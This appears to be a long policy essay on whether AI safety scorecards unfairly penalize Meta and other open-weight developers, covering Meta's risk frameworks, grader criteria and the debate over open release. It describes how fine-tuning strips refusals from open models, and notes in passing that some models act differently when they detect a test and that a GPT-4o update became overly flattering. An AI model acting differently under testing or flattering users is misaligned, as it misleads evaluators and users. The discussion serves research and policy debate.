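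Meta scored 10% for deployment thresholds. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to Meta's promise to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate". Meta could have defined the term as easily for an open model as for a closed one.

In another passage, Meta promised to stress-test its safeguards, but only for "models that are not being considered for external release". The promise therefore excluded open models, which Meta could not recall once released. It still helped Meta score 25% on a criterion where nobody scored higher.

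Openness could have only a modest effect on Meta's total. Suppose it explained the whole gap between Meta and Anthropic in risk treatment, including the part due to Meta's thin description of security. Raising Meta's risk treatment score from 20% to Anthropic's 41% would add about 5 points to its overall score. That would put Meta at about 26%, ahead of G42 but still well behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The deployment thresholds are scored under risk analysis, where Meta was already within a point of the best score.

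### The April 2026 framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaced the first document. It adds loss of control to the two original risk areas. Meta also says more research is needed before it can set thresholds for the risks from nuclear and radiological weapons and from AI systems that operate physical machines such as drones.

The definition of a frontier model is wider too. It now takes in models that are likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's own existing ones, and any model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Meta also changed what it promises to do at each risk level:

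| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations, if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy, with any mitigations depending on test results and the kind of release |

A model now counts as high-risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of the scenarios, by which Meta means being a material factor in the outcome. It counts as critical if continued development alone could do the same, or if release would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

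Meta gives numbers for some of its tests. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and will not deploy it until Meta has tested it on harder ones. In Meta's biology example, an acceptable model gives safe answers to at least 80% of the dangerous questions in one test, and to 40% when the questioner uses known tricks to get around its refusals.

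Stelling and colleagues had found almost no measurable targets for safeguards against misuse at any company in their study, and no framework scored above 10% on that criterion. But Meta's biology figures are lenient, since a model could answer three in five of those questions unsafely under attack and still meet Meta's example. Meta adds that it may set stricter targets for more capable models. The Future of Life Institute evidently found the numbers inadequate, since it still asked Meta for measurable thresholds in July.

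Several of the new rules concern releasing weights. Meta applies the same three levels to open and closed models but promises to test the models against different attackers. For a closed model, it assumes an attacker who can only send requests. For an open-weight model, or a closed one that customers can fine-tune, it also assumes someone who can retrain the model. Before such a release, Meta says it will train the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. If Meta later publishes the weights of a closed model, it promises to update the public report on that model's risks.

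As written, these rules are strict. Meta could not publish the weights of a high-risk model and rely on refusals that ordinary fine-tuning would remove. The new text also drops the old exemption, so the promise to test safeguards now covers open releases. For hacking and fraud, Meta compares the cost of an attack with what it would be without any frontier AI, which makes it harder to justify a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's open model that can already do the same.

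The governance section is also fuller. Meta makes its chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk responsible for the process, and says that an internal team periodically reviews how the company manages risk. SaferAI gave the first framework no credit for a risk executive, so this change should earn some. But the director who carries out the risk assessments may also approve a model for deployment. Stelling and colleagues similarly could not tell whether the holder of a comparable post at Anthropic makes the decisions or challenges them. Meta still does not promise an outside audit of whether it follows the framework.

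### The weakened commitment to pause

The Index's reviewers found that Meta and three rivals had retreated from safety pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the companies' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

Meta has weakened its commitment, but probably by less than the change from "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations" suggests. In the body of the new framework, Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If the safeguards failed, it would still have to stop. More models should also trigger the rules, because the test for reaching the upper levels is now wider.

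However, under the threshold table, catastrophic risks only have to be "within acceptable levels" for development to continue, and Meta doesn't define acceptable. Meta also says it weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks in these decisions. A company under pressure to keep up with its rivals could use that wording to justify continuing. Under the first framework, outsiders could at least have checked whether Meta had stopped development.

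### Promises and practice

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's method rewards what companies promise over what they do, and that it may also underrate a company that is careful but writes little down. They argue that their criteria cover things a company ought to document publicly, so failing to document them is itself a fault.

Any error in Meta's rating is more likely to be in its favour. Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch, which assesses conduct as well as documents, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They attribute Meta's better result in their own study to firmer wording, since DeepMind hedges more of its commitments with phrases such as "if deemed necessary". They even gave Meta 10% towards a numerical risk tolerance because it said it hoped its framework would encourage research on measuring risks.

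The release of Muse Spark is the closest thing to a test of whether Meta's written rules constrain the company. Meta rated the model's chemical and biological weapons risk as high before safeguards were applied, and the rule for that level in Meta's first framework was "Do not release". Meta replaced that rule on 7 April and released Muse Spark the next day.

This does not prove that Meta broke its old promise, because Muse Spark might have passed under the old rules too. The first framework already allowed for safeguards that would bring a model down to moderate risk, and its test for the upper levels was narrower. But the timing is awkward, and Meta gives no reason for the new thresholds in the change log, even though the new framework says it will justify each modification there.

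## The view that the criteria penalize open release

People who think the scorecards are unfair to open-weight developers say graders award points for controls that only the developer of a closed model can apply, such as checking customers' identities or withdrawing a faulty version.

If this view is right, part of a low grade is an openness penalty, meaning points a developer loses for releasing weights, whatever else it does. The penalty is direct if a criterion treats release itself as a fault, and indirect if a criterion requires something that release makes impossible. The scorecards that grade Meta contain both kinds, though most of their criteria have little to do with release and a few favour it.

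### Who makes the complaint

Mistral has made the complaint most plainly. After coming last in the AI Safety Index in July 2026, it told Axios that the approach penalizes open-source efforts such as its own. The company said that businesses that download a Mistral model decide how to fine-tune and deploy it, and can build in the safety controls their work requires. It added that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else is also a risk, and that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on that power.

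The first part of this argument is about who should be responsible for safety. A bank might screen everything a Mistral model writes before the bank's customers see it, but safety benchmarks test the model without the bank's controls. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are benchmarks, so a company that leaves such controls to businesses like the bank can expect to do badly on them. The Index's reviewers found that Mistral and DeepSeek performed much worse on benchmarks than the other companies. But the benchmarks penalize shipping a model with weak safeguards, and a company can avoid doing that and still publish the weights.

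*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the research group fast.ai, makes a related argument about regulation. It argues that open development lets more people, with more varied expertise, find and counter threats, as has happened in computer security. It also favours regulating high-risk applications, so that the people most responsible for a harm are directly liable for it. Someone who accepts this would object to more than a few of the Index's criteria, because the Index grades the companies that develop models and has no indicator for what their customers do.

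The Future of Life Institute partly agrees with Mistral about concentration of power, which it lists among the real-world harms that benchmarks fail to capture. But companies earn no credit for reducing that harm under any of the Index's 37 indicators, so Mistral has a fair point that the Index leaves out one of the main arguments for open release.

However, the complaint explains little of Mistral's result. Mistral got an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth. The Institute advised it to publish a safety framework and a governance structure, engage seriously with existential safety and improve its benchmark results, but did not advise it to stop releasing weights. Z.ai also publishes the weights of its flagship model, and it scored 0.88, above both Mistral (0.33) and xAI (0.65), which keeps its flagship closed.

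Meta is not known to have made this complaint. Its closest public statement is in the policies it published for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, which predate the Index. There Meta defended open release, saying that its work on Llama showed how companies could release open-source products "with safety in mind", but it did not object to any grader. By the time Mistral complained, Meta had a closed flagship model and less to gain from making the same argument.

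### The exchange over AI Lab Watch

People who share the graders' worries about AI made a more detailed version of the complaint. After Stein-Perlman announced AI Lab Watch in 2024, readers discussed its criteria in the comments. One commenter, posting as Dan H, was evidently Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, since he wrote as an insider about a California bill that the Center had co-sponsored. The Center also produces some of the benchmarks that the AI Safety Index uses.

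Hendrycks objected to a category called "deployment". He had expected it to ask about filters on a model's output, but the criteria seemed to take points away from companies that released weights. He found this odd, because it wasn't clear at the time that open release was harmful. He thought that if Stein-Perlman meant to penalize open release, the category's name should make that clear. He also disputed the site's statement that Meta released all of its weights. He pointed out that Meta had held back many of its image and video models because of deepfakes, so it was weighing risks and benefits to some extent.

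Another commenter, who had given Stein-Perlman feedback on the project, initially thought Hendrycks was wrong but agreed with him after checking the criteria. The first criterion was fair to open-weight developers, because a company could satisfy it either by offering its most powerful models only through an API or something similar, or by naming a risk-assessment result that would make it stop releasing weights.

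The problem was that the criteria that followed called for particular measures, such as enforcing rules against misuse and checking customers' identities. A developer cannot consistently impose either on people who download a model. The commenter added that these measures were not worth taking for the models of the time, which posed little risk, so a closed company might reasonably have skipped them too. The commenter proposed giving credit for a credible plan to introduce them once models became dangerous. Releasing a model like the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 would then not lower a developer's score, provided the release was part of a good overall policy.

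Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed. He suggested that a company should be able to pass the identity-check criterion by showing it was prepared to start checks at a stated level of danger, provided that level was not too high. He also noticed that his site described some criteria as requiring companies to keep their weights private, which contradicted the principle he had just accepted. But he had put little effort into such details because he didn't think fixing them would change any company's score.

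The second commenter pointed out that the proposed repair would let companies earn points just by saying they would do something later. For weight security, the commenter wanted companies to demonstrate real protection. The repair would also help open-weight developers only when they release weak models. A company that promised to check identities above some level of danger would have to stop publishing weights at that level, since it can't check who downloads a copy from someone else. The criterion would therefore still penalize the release of dangerous models. Many people who worry about severe risks would consider that the right result.

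Hendrycks thought the scorecard was also unfair to large technology companies in ways unrelated to release. He considered the security scores backward, because companies with long experience protecting data had done worse than startups. He also objected to a claim that companies outside the leading group published almost no research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Meta published dozens of papers it called alignment research. Hendrycks thought such papers mainly improved models' general abilities, but he wanted the grader to explain what counted as alignment research.

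Stein-Perlman's claim that the flaw affected no scores is hard to check because he later rebuilt the scorecard. He announced the new version in his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*, in May 2025.

The category weights in the new version suggest that openness had little to do with Meta's score of 5%. Risk assessment and scheming prevention make up 48% of the total. Even if all 5 of Meta's points came from these two categories, it missed 43 of the 48 available. A company can do much of the work in these categories before it decides how to release a model.

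The new version also seems to fix part of the problem the commenters found. In it, Stein-Perlman asked companies to prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse "for deployments via API", and only once their models could enable catastrophic harm. Companies with weak models therefore don't need expensive controls to meet the criterion. The wording gives less guidance on how to grade a company that publishes a dangerous model's weights and so has no API to protect. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, seven months before Meta released Muse Spark, so he never graded Meta when its flagship model was closed.

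### Weights and misuse in the 2023 review

Stein-Perlman also worked on an earlier assessment that shows the connection between open release and Meta's low score more clearly. On 27 October 2023, shortly before its AI Safety Summit, the UK government published 42 recommended practices for companies developing the most advanced models. Six companies published their safety policies the same day at the government's request.

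Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then compared the two in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (2023), which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published. Fifteen researchers gave each company 2 points for every practice it met, 1 for a "maybe" and 0 for a failure, for a maximum score of 84. At least two people checked each score.

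| Company | Share of available points |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

Meta scored 48%, an F on the reviewers' scale. The company did well on research into AI risks but lost most of its points on security controls (including the protection of model weights) and on preventing and monitoring misuse. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledged that this "obviously touches on the emotive debate" about open-sourcing advanced models, in which Meta had taken a strong position.

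They also quoted the government, which accepted that open access to low-risk models could improve safety through public testing. But it noted that developers who released higher-risk models openly could not use many of its methods for preventing misuse. These developers could still take some steps, such as trying to enforce their licences, but an API offered more ways to control misuse, including rolling a model back to an earlier version.

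The government knew that open-weight developers couldn't follow some of its recommendations, and the reviewers scored Meta against those recommendations anyway. This is an indirect penalty on openness, and it is better documented than any in the later scorecards. The reviewers took the recommendations from the government, so they can't have designed them to hurt Meta. The penalty is just as large, but anyone who objects to it has to dispute the government's advice as well as the review.

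Open release probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Meta and its rivals. None of the six companies met the practice of preparing for the worst cases of misuse, including through rapid rollback and withdrawal, so that practice didn't put Meta behind. By a rough conversion, Meta had 40 of the 84 points, Amazon 49 and OpenAI 62. Meta could have matched Amazon by fully meeting four or five of the practices it had failed, and the misuse and security categories could plausibly account for that many. It would have needed 11 to match OpenAI.

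Even in the security category, Meta may have lost some points for reasons other than openness, since it also had unreleased models to protect. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues don't say how much of the loss came from release and how much from gaps in Meta's description of its security. They called their work a rapid review and invited criticism of it. They also published the scoring spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own scores and see how the totals changed. A reader could use it to remove the disputed practices and grade Meta again.

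### The AI Safety Index's criteria

Of the Index's 37 indicators, seven have a clear connection with whether a company publishes its weights:

| Indicator | Domain | Likely effect of open release |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning | Current harms | Direct penalty, unless the safeguards resist tampering |
| Watermarking | Current harms | Indirect penalty: whoever runs a copy can leave the watermark out |
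| Major incidents and response | Current harms | Mixed: the developer can't recall copies, but may also have less misuse on its record |
| Risk treatment | Safety frameworks | Indirect penalty: some safeguards are impossible after release |
| Serious incident reporting | Information sharing | Indirect penalty: the developer sees less misuse to report |
| User privacy | Current harms | Advantage: customers can run the model privately |
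| Support for outside safety research | Existential safety | Advantage: access to models counts as support |

The other 30 mostly cover testing before release, internal controls, whistleblowing, published documents and public commitments. A few could still matter indirectly. For example, a company that opposed a safety bill because it would restrict open models might lose marks for its policy engagement. The count doesn't show how many points are at stake, since reviewers can give one indicator more weight than several others.

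#### Protection against fine-tuning

Only the fine-tuning indicator describes the release of weights as a problem. It assesses whether a company's safeguards survive when someone trains the model further. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes fine-tuning on the company's own platform, where its filters stay active, from a full release of weights, after which users may disable every protection "unless tamper-resistant controls are in place".

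An open-weight developer could therefore pass, but none did in 2026 because the Institute's staff recorded no tamper-resistant safeguards for any company's open models. If a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning or its policy on releasing weights, the staff assume that the public can neither fine-tune its models nor access their weights. This assumption benefits the company, whereas elsewhere in the Index silence usually leaves a company with less evidence in its favour.

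In Meta's 2026 entry, the staff credited the company with protecting the weights of Muse Spark, its flagship at the time, but faulted it for having previously released open models, most recently Llama 4 Maverick, with no tamper-resistant safeguards. Counting an older model isn't unreasonable, since copies of Llama 4 remain in circulation and Meta cannot withdraw them.

However, the staff did not treat every company alike. OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some less capable models (gpt-oss and Gemma). The staff noted these releases in the two companies' entries, but not whether the models have tamper-resistant safeguards. For Meta, xAI and Alibaba, which have also released the weights of models other than their current flagships, the staff stated that there are no such safeguards. The difference may be an oversight, and the reviewers may have known enough to correct for it. But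 a reviewer who relied on the grading sheet could have marked Meta down for something the staff did not mention for OpenAI or Google.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (December 2025) already included the indicator. Meta's flagship was then the open-weight Llama 4, so any direct penalty was probably larger. Yet Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ in that edition to D- once its flagship was closed, so other evidence in that domain evidently mattered more.

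#### Watermarks

Watermarking is harder after an open release. Google's text watermark, for instance, influences which words the model chooses. Someone who runs a downloaded model controls how it selects words and can leave the watermark out.

But openness doesn't explain the watermarking results in 2026. The staff credited DeepSeek and Z.ai, which both publish their flagships' weights, because a Chinese national standard requires companies to label AI-generated content. OpenAI, whose flagship is closed, got a "no" for text because it had developed a watermark but not deployed it. Meta could have watermarked its assistant's text, as it already does its images. The staff had apparently not updated all of Meta's entry, which still includes the explanation that the Llama 4 models cannot generate images.

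#### Incidents, monitoring and rollback

A company with closed models can earn credit by catching misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack about 30 organizations. It banned the accounts, notified victims, worked with the authorities and published a report. The Index's staff recorded all of this as part of Anthropic's response. If the group had used a downloaded model, the developer would have had no accounts to ban and might never have learned of the attack.

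An open-weight developer can't earn credit for responding to misuse it doesn't see, but it may also avoid blame for the harm. Anthropic's discovery put a serious incident on its own record. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all publish the weights of their flagship models. Someone has probably misused those models, but none of the incidents listed for the three companies involves a downloaded copy. DeepSeek's entry describes an exposed database and attacks on its service, Z.ai's describes the excessive collection of user data, and Mistral's describes the theft of source code.

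The staff also recorded OpenAI's ability to roll back a model worldwide, which it used after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. An open-weight developer could withdraw a bad version from its own service but not from other people's computers. In 2026 Meta was running Muse Spark itself, so it could in principle have claimed the same ability as OpenAI. Meta answered the Institute's survey, but its entry lists no rollback ability.

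The evidence on rollback is not entirely reliable. Alibaba's entry cites the company survey as evidence of a tested ability to roll back a model within 12 hours, but the Institute says Alibaba did not answer the 2026 survey.

#### Credit for openness

The user-privacy indicator gives a company credit if customers can run its most advanced models privately. DeepSeek and Z.ai got a "yes", while OpenAI and Google got a "no" with a note that they had released less powerful models.

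Meta's entry also appears to be a "yes", but it is hard to be sure because the row has only eight entries for nine companies. If it is, it contradicts the fine-tuning indicator two pages earlier, where the staff described the weights of Meta's flagship as protected. The staff may have carried the answer over from the Llama 4 edition, in which case Meta could have received credit for private hosting that its flagship no longer allowed.

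The indicator on support for outside safety research counts access to models, along with funding, mentorship and collaboration. Publishing weights is one way to give researchers that access. This helps an open-weight developer's grade only modestly, because the domain containing the indicator also covers three other subjects. Meta still got an F in that domain during its Llama years.

Open release can also make evidence easier to gather, because anyone can run a safety benchmark on a model they have downloaded. Muse Spark's benchmark results may have been missing in 2026 because Meta offered the model mainly through its own apps. By not releasing its flagship openly, Meta may therefore have lost a chance to show good results or avoided showing bad ones.

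### The dispute over the panel

Some criticism of the Index is about who gives the grades. Axios pointed out that the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share serious concerns about advanced systems. When the July 2026 edition came out, Max Tegmark, the Institute's chair, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", and Russell gave similar warnings at a UN conference in Geneva that week.

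According to the Future of Life Institute's description of its panel, Krueger also initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk and founded an organization called Evitable. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. None of the seven biographies mentions work on developing or releasing open models. A defender of open release could reasonably worry that such a panel would treat the dangers of publishing weights as obvious and think less about the benefits.

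The Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and sought specialists from different fields and regions. It also admits that "panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments", and that letting experts choose their own weightings makes the grading less consistent. This doesn't rule out bias against open release, because reviewers without financial conflicts can still share an outlook, and the Institute chooses both the reviewers and the indicators.

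Still, people can worry about catastrophic risk without opposing open release. Those who objected to AI Lab Watch's deployment criteria were themselves worried about such risks. The statement that Krueger initiated was published by the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works. A panel alarmed about AI would probably also mark closed companies harshly, and this one gave no company more than a C+. If the reviewers' outlook lowers every company's grade by about the same amount, it makes Meta's own grade worse but doesn't change how Meta compares with OpenAI.

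The outlook matters more when companies disagree about the risks themselves. The Institute criticized Mistral's leaders for downplaying and sometimes dismissing the dangers of frontier AI, which counts against a company in the existential-safety domain. Someone who thinks these dangers are exaggerated would say that Mistral lost marks for holding a different opinion. That is a real objection to the Index, but it would apply equally to a closed company whose leaders said the same things.

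The Institute gives reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies by American and European assumptions. It describes no comparable guide to what a developer can control after publishing weights. A page or two would let reviewers decide openly whether to excuse a company for lacking a rollback plan or blame it for choosing a kind of release that makes rollback impossible.

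## The view that open release should cost points

A company that publishes a model's weights can't have a plan for recalling the model, and some people think its grade should be lower as a result. In their view, a safety grade should measure how well a developer can limit the harm its models do. A developer that publishes weights has given up some of its means of doing so, and they don't accept that choice as an excuse. This argument is strong for dangerous models but much weaker for harmless ones, so it gives little support to a fixed deduction for every open release.

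### What a developer gives up

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) was an early full statement of the argument. They wrote that open release has no "undo" function. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version, but people who have the old one can keep using it, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has a good reason to do so.

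OpenAI could roll back its over-flattering update to GPT-4o, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

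Hugging Face could take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes removal as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but not to a determined person who can find a copy elsewhere. Businesses that build products on the model also inherit any flaws it has.

Closed developers can lose control too, if someone steals their weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but warned that current security may not stop the most capable attackers.

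Open release is also irreversible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Waiting is therefore most valuable when the developer might still learn something important about the model. This is often the case, because tests before release can miss dangers and some models now behave differently when they detect a test. Open release is therefore a safety decision even for a company that tests well.

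### How long safeguards last

Losing the other controls matters more because a model's refusals mostly don't survive retraining at present. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes a growing body of research finding that safety behaviour added by fine-tuning is shallow, and that anyone who has the weights can reverse it with few resources. Customers have sometimes used fine-tuning services to remove refusals from closed models too, but the company running the service can cut them off.

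In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel counted thousands of open models on Hugging Face that had been altered to remove refusals, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Most people who download these models probably don't intend serious harm. But Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so some of the harm is already happening.

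Fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals, even when the data is harmless and commonly used. This complicates Mistral's argument that its business customers can add the controls they need, because those customers may also damage the existing safeguards.

Researchers have been trying to build safeguards that resist tampering. Casper and colleagues report that the best of these held for only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them, though designers often report that their safeguards withstand retraining on thousands of harmful examples. Safeguards that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult, and they aren't sure that even this is possible.

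The defences are also hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) found that earlier studies had used such different attacks and measures that nobody could tell which defences were promising. The paper introduces a common test and reports results for 21 open-weight models, some with added defences.

The most encouraging results come from removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers did this for knowledge related to biological threats. Their filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, more than earlier studies had tested. Casper and O'Brien worked on this experiment as well as on the 2026 review, which is a reason to want confirmation from other groups. Filtering is also less of a general solution than these figures might suggest:

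- It seems to work for whole bodies of specialist knowledge, but not for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests.
- A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example in a scientific paper.
- It may not help with hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.
- OpenAI's researchers tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective.

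The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists the real-world effectiveness of all these techniques as a key gap in the evidence. So when the AI Safety Index marks companies down for open models without tamper-resistant safeguards, it penalizes them for lacking something no developer can yet reliably provide. Someone who thinks open release should lower a company's score would say the criterion is working as it should, because the protection is missing.

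### The marginal-risk reply

None of this shows that any particular release is dangerous. If a model lacks the ability to help someone build a weapon, removing its refusals doesn't give it that ability. Defenders of open release therefore want graders to look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models, other open models and existing tools. The NTIA, a US government agency, took a similar position in 2024. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor models and act as they improved.

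Marginal risk seems like the right thing to care about, but it is hard to use as a standard, partly because the baseline moves. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was no more dangerous than models already available. Petropoulos and colleagues call this standard a "moving target", since each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, for illustration, that ten models in a row each raise the total risk by 5%. Each might look acceptable on its own, but together they would raise it by about 63%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning without the numbers.

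Other open models are a more informative baseline for judging an open model's risk than closed models are. An open model may look harmless next to a more capable closed one, but that comparison only works if attackers can get the same help from the closed model. They can to some extent, because attempts to get around the safeguards of closed models still succeed at a high rate. However, the developer of a closed model can ban the attacker or fix the weakness.

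A model can also be weak in general and still do a particular kind of harm. The image models used to make abuse material didn't need advanced reasoning. A much less capable model could have had the same fault as GPT-4o, since the fault wasn't a dangerous ability. So the power to withdraw a model still has value even if the marginal risk of bioterrorism is low.

Finally, someone has to measure the marginal risk. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation approaches suited to open-weight models and checks 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Meta left a similar gap with Llama 4, which it released without publishing an assessment of the model against its own safety framework (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025,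 *Beyond the Binary*). Llama 4 performed worse than expected, so it may well have added very little risk, but Meta gave outsiders no way to check. Any points deducted for that would be for missing evidence, and a closed company could deserve the same deduction.

### The safety benefits of openness

Defenders of open release also object to counting only its risks. They claim it has safety benefits too, the clearest of which is outside scrutiny. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. The case against relying on safeguards in open models therefore depends partly on research that open models made possible.

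Private use has some safety value beyond keeping data confidential. It lets security teams adapt a model and run it on their own machines during an attack, without depending on a few suppliers.

The largest claim made for open release is that it distributes power. In an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, as reported in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Meta has an interest in this argument because it competes with those companies, but people with less at stake say similar things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the distribution of power and fewer single points of failure among the benefits of open-weight models, but also warns that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards.

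Seger and colleagues reply that developers can provide many of these benefits with less risk by giving researchers and auditors deeper access under agreed conditions, or by widening access in stages. This seems to work well for scrutiny, since vetted researchers can examine a model without its weights being public. It does little to address concerns about power, because the developer still decides who gets access and can take it away. Seger and colleagues suggest democratic oversight of such decisions, but that would need institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

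Defenders of a given release can't easily claim both that it is harmless because the model is weak and that it is an important counterweight to OpenAI's power. A model far behind the best closed ones adds little risk but also does little to check the companies that own them, while a model strong enough to compete with them is more likely to be dangerous. This problem doesn't apply in the same way to research and private use, since older and smaller models are often good enough for both.

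### A model behind the frontier

Inkling is a fair test of the view that scorecards should always deduct points for open release. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company, published the model's weights in July 2026. The company wanted a model that customers could adapt and was not trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

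Thinking Machines assumed that users would strip out Inkling's refusals. After internal and outside tests, some on versions trained to comply with harmful requests, it concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. If that is right, being unable to recall Inkling matters little for catastrophic misuse, because an attacker who lost access to it could download another model at least as useful.

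A large deduction for Inkling would therefore be a mistake. It would treat the release much like the release of a model that could help with a biological attack, and a company that expected the same penalty for both would have less reason to distinguish between them. Some deduction may still be fair for ordinary defects that the company could no longer fix in every copy. The conclusion about Inkling is also the developer's own, though others can test it on the weights.

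### A model over its developer's danger threshold

The argument for a penalty is much stronger when a developer's own tests show that a model is dangerous without safeguards, which is now a realistic possibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Molchanovskyi and colleagues, 2025) records that three leading developers strengthened the safeguards on new models after internal testing.

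For example, Meta rated Muse Spark as high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. If those safeguards are mainly refusals and filters, publishing the weights would let anyone return the model to its high-risk state. The remaining risk would then be higher even though the company and its testing hadn't changed, and a score that didn't fall wouldn't reflect that increase.

This case may soon become real. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Meta promised to open the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. If that version is also high-risk without safeguards, Meta's framework would require its risk to stay moderate or lower even after hostile retraining.

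OpenAI has made a similar distinction. It treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having reached its "High" level of biological and chemical capability, but still released it. For gpt-oss, it tested whether even a maliciously retrained version would reach that level, and reported that it did not. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) says the company gave more weight than in earlier releases to the harm the model would add, because it could do so little after release. Outside graders would therefore have a precedent for taking points off when a developer opens a high-risk model.

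Supporters of openness can still say that a dangerous model is useful to defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds, an open model with similar skills could appear by about spring 2027. Security teams could use it to find and fix flaws, and attackers could use it against unpatched systems. Thinking Machines says the net effect is uncertain and concludes that defenders should get access first. That conclusion supports delaying an open release and gives little support to publishing the weights immediately.

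### Where the two sides part

Fewer people disagree about extreme cases than the public argument suggests. According to TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*, Meta wrote when it published its first framework that "open sourcing AI is not optional; it is essential", but also said it would withhold high-risk models. Seger and colleagues, who are much more worried about open release, say only that some models will be too risky to open "at least initially" and may become safe to open as society's defences improve.

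Recent proposals for tiered release build on this agreement. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk stays broadly acceptable even with its safeguards removed. It should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or widen access in stages, and it should suspend the release of a red-zone model. Tse and colleagues also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because publication gives it to every kind of attacker at once.

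Z.ai wrote this framework with Concordia AI, a safety organization. The framework recommends light rules for models well behind the frontier, and Z.ai has an interest in such rules. Z.ai also accepts stricter thresholds for open models, which is more telling because those thresholds could delay its own releases. Z.ai says it gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

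The two sides disagree about what to do when the evidence is thin, which Paskov and colleagues' count suggests is usually the case. The NTIA's position in 2024 was to leave weights open until there was evidence that justified restricting them. Özcan and colleagues would open an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that its developer can mitigate the risks. The NTIA's rule therefore permits the open release of a capable model that nobody has tested properly, while Özcan and colleagues' rule forbids it. A grader who follows Özcan and colleagues will deduct points for the release itself, even if nobody can show that it did any harm.

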